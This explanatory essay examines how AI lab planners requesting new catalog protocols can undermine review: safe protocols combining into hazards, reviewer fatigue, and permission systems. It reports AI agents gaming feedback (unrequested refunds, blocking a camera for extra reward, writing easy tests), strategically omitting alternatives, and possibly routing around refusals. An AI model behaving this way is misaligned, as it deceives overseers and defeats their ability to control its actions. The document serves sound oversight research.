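A planner might not need training to develop the habit. Shao and colleagues gave models written histories of past interactions, with the feedback each had received. In an example from their paper, a customer service agent notices that refunds bring good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. Across 40 test cases, leading models chose the action that had worked in the past more than 60% of the time, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to create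 this conflict, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But a planner that keeps a notebook of approved and refused requests has a similar record to learn from.

### Asking now for something to use later

People often request things they will need later. For example, a scientist may order a detector in March for an experiment in June and say so on the form. A request is worrying when the planner leaves out the later use because it expects the reviewer to refuse that use.

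Suppose the list of six had a seventh candidate, G, with no side effect and a gain of only 1 on its own, but which would make a later addition worth 12. A planner that considers only immediate gains would rank G last, while one that plans ahead would rank it much higher. An early request for G therefore gives a reviewer a reason to ask what G is for.

A planner can also act strategically by leaving protocols out of its requests. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), an economic analysis of proposals within organizations, covers proposers who hide projects that would be better for the person deciding. A strategic planner might leave out D because D would make C look bad. The planner in the original example also left out D, but only because D had the fourth-largest gain. Both planners would submit the same list, so the reviewer would have to ask what else the planner had considered, and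 an honest planner would mention D.

To follow such a strategy, a planner needs a goal that extends beyond the current task and a fairly good model of what the reviewer will accept, both now and later. It also needs a way to keep the plan between sessions. If it starts each session without memory of the last, it has to store the plan in its notes, where people may be able to read it.

In theory, a patient proposer can be very powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, adapting each to what earlier votes have put in place. The voters understand the proposer's strategy, and the proposer can't make binding promises about later proposals. Under conditions that hold in many settings, the proposer still gets their favorite outcome, whatever the starting point.

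This result applies to a group of voters, where a different majority can support each step. A single reviewer who has consistent preferences and judges every change correctly can't be led step by step to a catalog they like less than the original. *Art of Waiting*, an unpublished manuscript, also suggests that a lone reviewer has some power. It models a reviewer who can only accept or reject repeated proposals. If proposals can come often enough, there is an equilibrium in which the reviewer does as well as if they could commit to a rule in advance. In that equilibrium, both sides wait many rounds before settling on a project that the proposer strongly prefers and the reviewer likes less. A laboratory may find it hard to wait that long, since every refusal delays an experiment.

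The experimental evidence for deliberate strategy is weak. The model that wrote easy tests did prepare its own later success, but over only two steps, and training could have produced the habit without any planning. In a simpler experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world could push one box into a hole, as intended, or first block a camera and then collect the reward for two boxes. Agents trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera, while one that considered only the next step did not. This suggests that a long horizon matters, but the agents' task was much simpler than anticipating a reviewer's decisions months ahead.

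The 2026 tests of overly powerful tools don't fill the gap. Yang and colleagues limited each task to five turns and gave the model no later menu to prepare for. One result from Parkinson and colleagues is evidence against strategy. Their accurate labels reduced overuse in every model that measurably overused powerful tools, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. A model trying to gain power could have used the accurate labels to find the most powerful tools, so the improvement suggests that much of the problem was inattention.

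### The case for welcoming requests

A laboratory could take these concerns too far by discouraging requests. The planner has processed all the results and may have identified a missing material that is holding up the research, which people may not have noticed. The laboratory would lose this information and gain little safety, because the planner would still have the same objective.

A planner that requests a new protocol is also behaving as its designers intended, because it has left the decision to a person when it could have looked for a way around the catalog. Arbital lists the chance to question the user before and during a task as one reason an AI that carries out limited orders may be easier to make safe than one that acts independently. If a laboratory treated every request as a sign of bad intent, its staff might stop passing on the planner's suggestions, and the laboratory would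 then know less about what the planner was trying to do.

The best argument against the more alarming explanations is that a planner with no stake beyond the present task has no reason to shape later versions of the catalog. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can have control incentives over every later state and reward. An agent trained to optimize only the current step has such incentives over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones.

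The proof covers only the incentives that this training creates. A model could still have longer-term goals from other parts of its training, or a company could favor persuasive planners when it chooses which version to keep. Even a planner that considers only the current step can have an incentive to mislead the reviewer about its current request.

For a planner with a single narrow task and no memory between sessions, though, the argument makes a learned incentive or a long-term strategy unlikely, but it doesn't make selection any less likely. If all six candidates would help with today's experiment, a planner choosing only for that experiment would still request A, B and C, and those three would stay in the catalog afterward.

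## Can a catalog become unsafe when every addition is safe?

Protocols that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one protocol screws an airtight cap onto a glass vessel, and another keeps a vessel in an oven at 150 °C for an hour. A capped vessel of water is harmless at room temperature, and an open one in the oven just boils dry. But if the planner caps a vessel half full of water and then puts it in the oven, steam and trapped air raise the pressure inside to about six times atmospheric pressure, which can burst the glass.

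This is an example of composition, in which approved protocols run in sequence or together have an effect that none has alone. The reviewers may have checked both protocols carefully. Those who approved the oven protocol assumed that steam could escape, and those who approved the cap assumed that the contents would stay cool. Both assumptions held until the two protocols were in the same catalog.

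### Counting the combinations

A laboratory could try to review combinations as well as single protocols. With 20 protocols, a planner that runs four in a row, repeats allowed, has 20<sup>4</sup>, or 160,000, possible sequences. Adding a 21st protocol raises this to 21<sup>4</sup>, or 194,481. Even if reviewers had examined every earlier sequence, this one approval would add 34,481 unexamined ones, of which 32,000 use the new protocol once, alongside old ones. Reading all 34,481 at a minute each would take a reviewer more than 14 weeks of full-time work.

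Adding a protocol to a catalog of *n* creates roughly *k* × *n*<sup>k−1</sup> new sequences of *k* steps, so each approval takes more work to check than the one before. The 22nd protocol would add 39,775 four-step sequences.

The reviewer has much less to check if they ignore order and repeats, and consider only which protocols a workflow contains. The new protocol then appears in 1,351 combinations of up to four, which would take about three days to read. Checking only the 20 new pairs would be faster still, but some dangers arise only when three protocols are combined. For example, capping and heating are safe together if the cap has a relief valve. If a cleaning protocol replaces the valve with a solid plug, the three protocols together can burst the glass, even though any two of them are safe.

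*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns this kind of check into a calculation. People first write rules such as "capped and hot together lead to a burst". A program starts with everything the planner can do, applies each rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. If a forbidden result appears, the set is unsafe. The check is fast even for a large catalog because its running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the catalog and its rules.

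Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while the combined set is not. The smallest example, like the capped vessel, has two capabilities and one rule that needs both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades. Joint conditions also seem to be common. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once. These were ordinary dependencies between software tools, though, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous.

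The method is also stricter than a laboratory would want. It treats a capability as permanent once the planner has it, so any catalog with both the cap and the oven counts as unsafe. But a chemist can safely heat an open vessel, let it cool and then cap it. A laboratory could pass the test by forbidding any planner to hold both protocols, but it would lose ordinary experiments that need both.

### The 1976 theorem

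A similar question came up in the 1970s about shared computers. If users may pass on access rights, can a series of permitted changes give someone access they shouldn't have? *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

They represented a system's permissions as an *access matrix*. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

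| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The command that let Joe read Data, for instance, checked that Sam owned the file and then entered "read" in Joe's cell.

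A system *leaks* a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that didn't contain it. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before checking for leaks, so that any leak found can happen without their help.

For a catalog, the rows would be planners, the columns would be protocols and materials, and the commands would be the laboratory's rules for granting approval. The question is whether a series of approvals that all follow the rules could ever give a planner the right to run a particular protocol.

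The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells and reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell as a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each rule becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters new ones. When the machine moves past the end of the tape it has used, a command creates a new subject.

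The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether this will happen, so no algorithm can answer every question about leaks. Harrison and colleagues add that even for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm works for every starting matrix.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands. One error came from overlooking that a subject can lose a right and then regain it. Under the 1976 paper's formal definition, this counts as a leak, but Tripunitara and Li argue that a more useful definition would compare each later matrix with the starting one. Restoring a withdrawn protocol to a catalog would then not count as giving the planner something new.

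The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't.

### Restrictions that make the question answerable

The question can be answered if the rules for changing permissions are restricted enough. Harrison and colleagues found two such restrictions. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system from the same year, now called the take-grant model, which can be checked very quickly.

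| Restriction | Difficulty of checking | What it would mean for a catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Each command makes a single change | Manageable for a fixed set of commands | One approval could add a protocol or give a planner permission to use it, but not both |
| No command creates anything | Possible, but probably very slow in the worst cases | The lists of protocols, materials and planners would be fixed, and approvals could only change who may use what |
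| Rights spread only by four simple rules (take-grant) | Time grows in proportion to the size of the system | New protocols could keep arriving, but permissions could spread only along recorded links |

The single-change rule works because a new object arrives without any rights attached. Creating many such objects gains nothing over creating one, so if a leak is possible, a fairly short sequence of commands will produce it, and an algorithm only has to search up to that length. Harrison and colleagues call systems limited to single-change commands "not terribly realistic", and the limit is unrealistic for laboratories too. In PUDA, the Singapore system, approving a new machine command makes two changes, because it adds the command to the catalog and lets every later agent use it.

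Banning creation makes the question answerable, but the problem is then *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists expect the hardest cases to take exponential time. The ban would also stop a laboratory from accepting new protocols, so it can't help the laboratory manage a growing catalog.

The take-grant system is more encouraging because it allows unlimited creation. A subject can take rights from another, grant its own rights, create something new or remove rights. Certain links in a diagram determine who can take from or grant to whom, so finding out whether a right can reach somebody is mostly a matter of following those links. A catalog can therefore keep growing and remain checkable if the rules for passing on permissions stay simple. But the result covers only permissions, and a planner with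 exactly the permissions people intended can still put a capped vessel in the oven.

### From permissions to physical effects

The 1976 proof needs an endless supply of new subjects to serve as tape. A laboratory has a finite number of machines, vessels and bottles, and each experiment has to end. So an algorithm that measured settings in fixed steps could, in principle, work through every situation the laboratory could reach. Harrison and colleagues made the same point about real computers, but warned that a finite limit does not make the question easy.

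Once people know about a danger and write a rule for it, checking the rule can be easy, even when there are far too many possible situations to examine one at a time. For example, 30 vessels that can each be capped or open, hot or cold, and full or empty have 8<sup>30</sup> possible situations, about 10<sup>27</sup>. To prevent a burst, a program only has to track whether each vessel is capped and whether it is about to be heated.

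The bigger problem is that nobody has a complete list of the rules. In the access matrix, each command's definition specifies exactly what it changes. A laboratory protocol may also leave a residue, soften a plastic part or produce an unexpected compound, and its description may include none of these effects. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted byproduct with the same mass as its target, so the instrument couldn't distinguish the two. The system continued to the next reactions and ended up with a mixture. Even a perfect algorithm would have failed here, because its record of the vessel's contents was wrong.

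A catalog comes closer to the theorem's conditions if one of its entries lets the planner run any computer program. One example of an AI agent with this ability, from Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), starts a harmless program and runs a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

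Franco and Gershenson conclude that allowlists can give only imperfect safety. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a list of 20 fixed protocols, because the planner can't request a dangerous program. But if the 21st entry is "run this script", their argument applies to whatever that script can control.

### When every step is authorized

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a sequence of individually authorized tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what the authorization was intended to allow. For example, an AI office assistant with permission to read customer records and send email could email the records to a stranger. Software that checks one call at a time would not detect the problem, because both calls are authorized.

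A leak in the 1976 sense puts a new right in the access matrix, but the damage in the office assistant and capped vessel examples can happen without any change to the matrix. A laboratory could therefore prove that its planner will never gain an unauthorized right, and a capped vessel could still break in its oven.

Chu's definition fits the laboratory problem better, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can check a matrix for a right, but only the reviewer knows the "intended scope" of an oven protocol unless somebody writes down that the vessel must be open. To detect semantic privilege escalation, a laboratory therefore has to record the assumptions behind each approval.

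Chu also treats this as an attack in which someone manipulates the agent, usually within one session. A planner could do the same thing without an attacker. It might cap a vessel to stop evaporation, then heat it to speed up the reaction. In a catalog, the dangerous combination may come from approvals months apart. Researchers have done little to measure threats that develop this slowly. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

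### Checking the whole run

A laboratory can avoid most of the counting problem by checking each complete plan before it runs, instead of examining every possible sequence in advance. If the planner proposes 100 workflows in a week, the software has to check those 100, and the rest of the 34,481 new sequences don't need checking until somebody wants to run them.

*AutoLab* (2026) describes a check of this kind for a physical testbed for wireless networks. A researcher submits one table of timed commands and another of starting positions. The software looks for timing conflicts, unsafe movements and invalid commands. It repeats the check when the laboratory's operator registers the files, so a user can't avoid it by editing them after the first check. Movement is usually easier to predict than chemistry, because a program can work out from positions and times whether two machines will collide.

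*ECM Contracts* (2026) does something similar for robot skills. Each skill comes with a declaration of the conditions it needs, and a prototype program checks whether pairs and longer chains of skills fit together. A skill must pass these checks before it moves from beta to stable. In a laboratory, the oven protocol's declaration could list an open vessel as a condition, and the program would reject any plan that capped the vessel first. But the prototype assumes that the declarations are true, which is risky if the planner that requests a new protocol also writes the declaration for it.

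*Safe-SDL* proposes a more ambitious check that simulates the physical process. When the planner requests a change, the software reserves the equipment and records its current state from sensors. It then runs the request in a *digital twin*, a computer model of the laboratory, and checks the whole path, since a plan can begin and end at safe temperatures but overheat in between. If the simulation stays within the limits, the machines carry out the request while sensors monitor for differences from the prediction. The last step is to confirm that the result matches the plan.

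In the paper's main example, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous jump in temperature, so the software rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes, and this version passes. Both plans use the same materials and the same kind of step, so a list of approved ingredients would not have distinguished them.

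The evidence that *Safe-SDL* works is thin. The paper cites benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognize laboratory hazards. These support having an independent check, but they don't test whether this one catches dangerous plans. The paper also discusses existing systems that use parts of the design. In October 2026, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, still described the Safe-SDL gate as proposed and stated that systematic hardware and safety validation had yet to be done.

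The design also depends on how well the simulation matches reality. *Safe-SDL* expects predictions for familiar reactions to be accurate enough if the laboratory leaves a margin for error. New reactions need cautious assumptions until people have measured how they behave. This is a serious limit for a growing catalog because the protocols that planners request often have the least data. Formal proofs can cover the small program that makes the final decision, but larger parts of the system have too many possible states.

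*MADS-CPS*, a framework presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, checks the record of a run. The laboratory declares in advance what the run must satisfy. A program then checks whether the required records exist and the run can be replayed, and it blocks irreversible actions unless the conditions are met. The developers tested it on eight challenge cases, and it identified every fault they had inserted. Replays matched the original runs in all the reported settings.

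These results show that a program can enforce the declared conditions, at least against faults its developers thought of. They provide little evidence about unexpected interactions. If nobody had included a pressure limit, a vessel could burst during a run that had complete records and replayed perfectly.

Even a good check on each plan can miss a combination that spans two runs. Suppose Monday's run leaves a capped vessel on the bench, and Tuesday's run puts it in the oven. Each plan contains only one of the two protocols. *Safe-SDL*'s record of the equipment's current state could prevent the accident, but only if a sensor can tell whether the vessel is capped.

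## Who reviews requests, and does review hold up when they keep coming?

Software can check a planner's experiments against rules people have written, but somebody still has to decide what enters the catalog. At Ginkgo, the only published criterion for adding a reagent was whether the team could buy it. American universities have much more detailed procedures for approving new experiments, and companies that make AI agents have had to invent ways to approve an agent's actions many times a day.

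### Biosafety committees

An American institution that receives support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on recombinant or synthetic DNA has to follow the agency's guidelines for all such research. A local biosafety committee applies them. NIH (2024) sorts experiments into six tiers, according to who must approve them:

| Experiment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the local committee, after at least 15 days of public comment |
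| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH staff and the local committee |
| Transferring the DNA into human participants | The local committee and any other authority with a say |
| Most work that inserts genes into disease-causing microbes | The local committee, before the work starts |
| Lower-risk work, such as making certain genetically modified rodents | Nobody in advance, but the researcher notifies the committee on starting |
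| Exempt work, such as handling DNA outside any cell or virus | Nobody |

Under the NIH rule, when an experiment needs advance approval only from the local committee, the researcher must state where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequences are, which organism will receive them, what carrier will deliver them, whether the organism will make a foreign protein, and how the laboratory will contain it. The rule doesn't require the researcher to explain why the experiment is worth doing or whether a safer one would answer the same question.

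The committee concentrates on hazard. The researcher writes the first risk assessment, starting from a four-level ranking of how dangerous each microbe is to healthy adults, and the committee has to approve it. NIH also warns them both that combining genes from several sources can produce an organism more dangerous than any of the originals.

The biosafety rules allow experiments they don't list, whereas a catalog excludes them. Under the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, an experiment that the guide doesn't mention falls into the notification tier, so a researcher can register it and start the same day. This default is workable because the higher tiers already cover known dangers, but it offers little protection against a danger nobody has thought of. The university compensates somewhat by making researchers register even exempt experiments.

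These tiers may soon change, because NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a new policy. The comment period ended on October 19, and NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in the fall.

### Animal committees

Committees that oversee animal research deal with something closer to catalog expansion, because researchers with an approved protocol often want to change it. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014), notice NOT-OD-14-126, divides the changes by who may accept them:

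- The committee, or a member it designates, must approve a new species, study objective or lead researcher, a switch to surgery that the animal survives, and anything that increases pain or affects staff safety.
- Staff may accept a different anesthetic or experimental substance, or a different number or type of procedures, if the change fits a policy the committee has approved and a veterinarian confirms that the policy suits the case.
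- Staff may accept more animals under such a policy without consulting the veterinarian.
- Staff may correct typing errors and update contact details without any policy.

The veterinarian can send any request to the committee, and must send any that fall outside the policy. The committee must review its policies at least every three years. A researcher who wants to use fewer animals than the committee approved doesn't need permission.

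A laboratory with an AI planner could copy much of this. The rule about objectives is especially useful because it makes an experiment's purpose part of what the committee approves. Under a similar rule, a planner given a new objective would have to justify its old protocols again, even if their steps had not changed.

Animal committees also have to consider alternatives. The federal regulations that the notice cites require researchers to look for alternatives to painful procedures and give an assurance that their work doesn't needlessly repeat earlier experiments.

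Researchers can make fewer change requests by asking for more at the start. NIH's *EXAMPLE IC ACUC Policy* (2021), a template for the agency's own animal committees, recommends making the original proposal broad enough, with ranges for its settings, to avoid unnecessary changes later. This saves everyone trivial paperwork, but it moves the decision to when people know least about the experiment and gives the researcher room that nobody has yet shown a need for. A planner that drafts its own limits, like the one in Toronto, could also avoid later requests by setting those limits broadly at the start.

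### Prompts, automated reviewers and standing rules

AI agents need permission more often than researchers do, and usually for smaller things. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. A system can prompt the user before each action, have a second model review the action, or apply rules the user set in advance, and many systems combine these methods.

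Four of the five products relied on prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user for every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but even with it on, a model sometimes approved an action, such as drafting an email, without telling the user. People may therefore wrongly believe they are reviewing every request.

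Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit the current project without review. For riskier actions, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) applies more than 20 default rules, looks for exceptions, and checks whether the user authorized the specific action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A catalog reviewer can't copy this design completely, because the explanation is a large part of a request to add a protocol.

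Standing rules settle a whole class of actions at once, for example by letting an agent read any file in a folder. In some of the 21 proposals, the system writes these rules for the user by predicting them from the task. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. In Claude Cowork, too, a user who had given a session access to a folder couldn't withdraw that access within the app.

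Here is how the five kinds of review compare:

| Reviewer | Need | Hazard | Alternatives | Earlier approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | Not required | The main subject | Not required | An experiment equivalent to an approved one can avoid the top tier |
| Animal committee | New objectives need approval, and so does a change of purpose | Pain, distress and staff safety | Required for painful procedures | Each change starts from the approved protocol |
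| User answering prompts | Up to the user | Up to the user | Up to the user | The user can often choose "always allow" |
| Claude Code's classifier | Whether the user authorized the action | A list of blocked effects | The agent looks for one after a refusal | It may mistake them for consent |
| Standing rules | Not considered case by case | Considered once, by category | Not considered | The rule is itself an earlier approval |

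Reviewers pay the least attention to alternatives. In the example of six candidate additions, the reviewer approved C without learning that D existed. Most of these procedures would not have revealed D, though an animal committee might have asked about alternatives.

A reviewer can also change a request before approving it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds information before it runs. A catalog reviewer could similarly approve a new solvent for one protocol instead of all of them.

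### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves the other 970. A reviewer who approves 970 at random has the same approval rate but lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, somebody has to know which requests were harmful.

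Anthropic tested human review by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting the automated reviewer, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so real users probably do better than 13.6%. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had as much at stake at the end as at the beginning.

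People do reject requests when they have something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users surely wanted a better plan rather than a safer one. Still, a request to add a protocol is more like a plan than a single command, so people would probably approve catalog additions less often than the 97% rate for individual permission requests.

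Whether review holds up depends on what the request contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases people had approved actions automatically, in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide, and some cases involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A request for "protocol 21, mixing, version 2" would also give a catalog reviewer too little information to decide.

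### Setting the rules first

If prompts wear people out, one remedy is to let them decide once, in advance, while they are fresh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

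One group approved every action one by one. A second saw only the actions that a model had flagged. A third set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Prompt for every action | Model flags actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
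| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who had set rules gave the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions as each action came up, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule.

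It isn't clear why they approved so much. They may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had set the rules. The most cautious people had also chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the people who set the rules also let through more unrequested actions in total.

In the group with the model, the problem was instead that people approved nearly half of the seven unrequested actions after the model had flagged all of them. When an automated reviewer passes difficult cases to a person, how strict the review is depends on that person.

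Yan's results are limited because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the one with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Unrequested actions also aren't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems reasonable.

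A catalog policy that uses the "ask" option for every new reagent leaves every decision to the reviewer, even though it sounds strict. The animal committees' system is better in this respect, because a committee-approved policy sets out what staff may accept and what they must pass on.

### What repeated approval means

A planner or its software could also learn from past decisions and stop asking about requests that people always approve. One reason not to is that people may have approved those requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably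 underreport this.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another described generating code three hours before a deadline and reading none of it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a preference. Software that learned from these approvals would treat a tired person's habits as rules to follow.

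Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A laboratory that refuses a protocol should say whether it objects to that protocol or to the whole approach. Otherwise the planner may return with a different protocol that has the same effect.

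*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed adding to public software projects. Unlike surveys and one-day experiments, a study like this can show what happens to a reviewer over months. Reviewing this code is closer to reviewing catalog additions than answering a permission prompt is, because accepted code stays in the project.

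The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The proposals didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

They think the best explanation is habituation, where reviewers look less closely as requests become familiar. But they didn't measure code quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more and would have had less to comment on. This is a serious alternative because the companies updated the agents during the study. The trend also varied by reviewer, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

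*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer every request can be less safe than sending a selection, because reviewers tire. In an invented example, a laboratory receives 100 requests a month, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who reads all 100 catches half the harmful ones, so five get through. If software instead sends the reviewer only the 20 most worrying requests, including nine of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those nine, about two get through. The benefit depends on the software choosing well. A planner that learned which requests the software doesn't send could avoid the reviewer altogether.

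A laboratory can measure its reviewers' attention without waiting for an accident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. A laboratory could occasionally submit a request with a deliberate hazard and withdraw it after the decision. Unlike an approval rate, this directly shows how often reviewers approve harmful requests.

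### Would another committee agree?

Slow review by several experts can also be unreliable, though it should avoid some of these problems. For *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had second committees at other institutions review 150 protocols that 50 American animal research committees had recently reviewed. The two verdicts on a protocol agreed no more often than expected by chance, even for painful or fatal procedures.

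Agreement at the level of chance means that one committee's verdict gave no information about what the other would decide. Two committees can still agree often by chance. If each approved 90% of protocols at random, they would agree on 82% of them. A committee reading another university's protocol also lacks local knowledge of the researcher and the facilities, so some of the disagreement may have had good reasons.

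A doubtful protocol is more likely to be approved if the requester can try again after a refusal. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving it. A planner that can ask three reviewers in turn has a 66% chance of getting it through. The laboratory can prevent this by recording refusals and requiring new information before anyone reconsiders a request.

### When a person carries the request

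A reviewer may scrutinize a planner's request but trust the same request from a colleague. Hospitals have some experience with this. Physicians can ask a hospital to add drugs to its formulary, the list of drugs it has approved. Drug companies want their products on the list, but the request reaches the hospital under a physician's name.

Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, compared the drug company dealings of physicians who had requested additions to one hospital's formulary with those of colleagues who had not. The results are odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by the other group's odds. A ratio of 1 means no association.

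Physicians who had accepted money from a company had 19.2 times other physicians' odds of requesting that company's drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 156.9, so the association is clear but its size is very uncertain.

Chren and Landefeld also found that physicians were more likely to have requested drugs from companies whose representatives they had met than from other companies (odds ratio 4.9, interval 3.2 to 7.4). For companies whose money they had accepted, the odds ratio was 1.7 (1.0 to 2.7). Because these comparisons are between companies, they are less likely to result from some physicians being keener on new drugs.

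None of this proves that the meetings or money caused the requests. A physician who already believes in a drug may contact its maker, and a company may prefer to fund physicians who already like its products. Chren and Landefeld adjusted for several other differences but couldn't assign meetings at random. Even if the meetings caused requests, some of the drugs may have been good additions that physicians would otherwise not have heard of.

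A scientist working with a planner is in a somewhat similar position. The planner doesn't pay anyone, but the scientist benefits if the experiment works and may get most of their information about the missing protocol from the planner. *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, a later review of research on these relationships, found that medical courses sponsored by drug companies highlighted the sponsor's drugs over others. Likewise, a planner's summary of the options could be accurate and still give most of its space to the protocol that best serves its objective.

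A laboratory could ask who first suggested a protocol and which parts of the request the planner wrote, much as a hospital can ask a physician about payments from a company. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. This may be difficult in a small laboratory, where everyone may want the experiment to succeed.

### Fifty harmful requests

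Even a careful reviewer makes mistakes eventually. Suppose a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each harmful request. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one of *n* harmful requests is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 64% for 50 requests. Those 50 could arrive over years, scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

A wrongly approved protocol stays in the catalog until somebody removes it, so the reviewer has to be right all 50 times. Under one-time permissions, the same mistake would allow only one harmful action.

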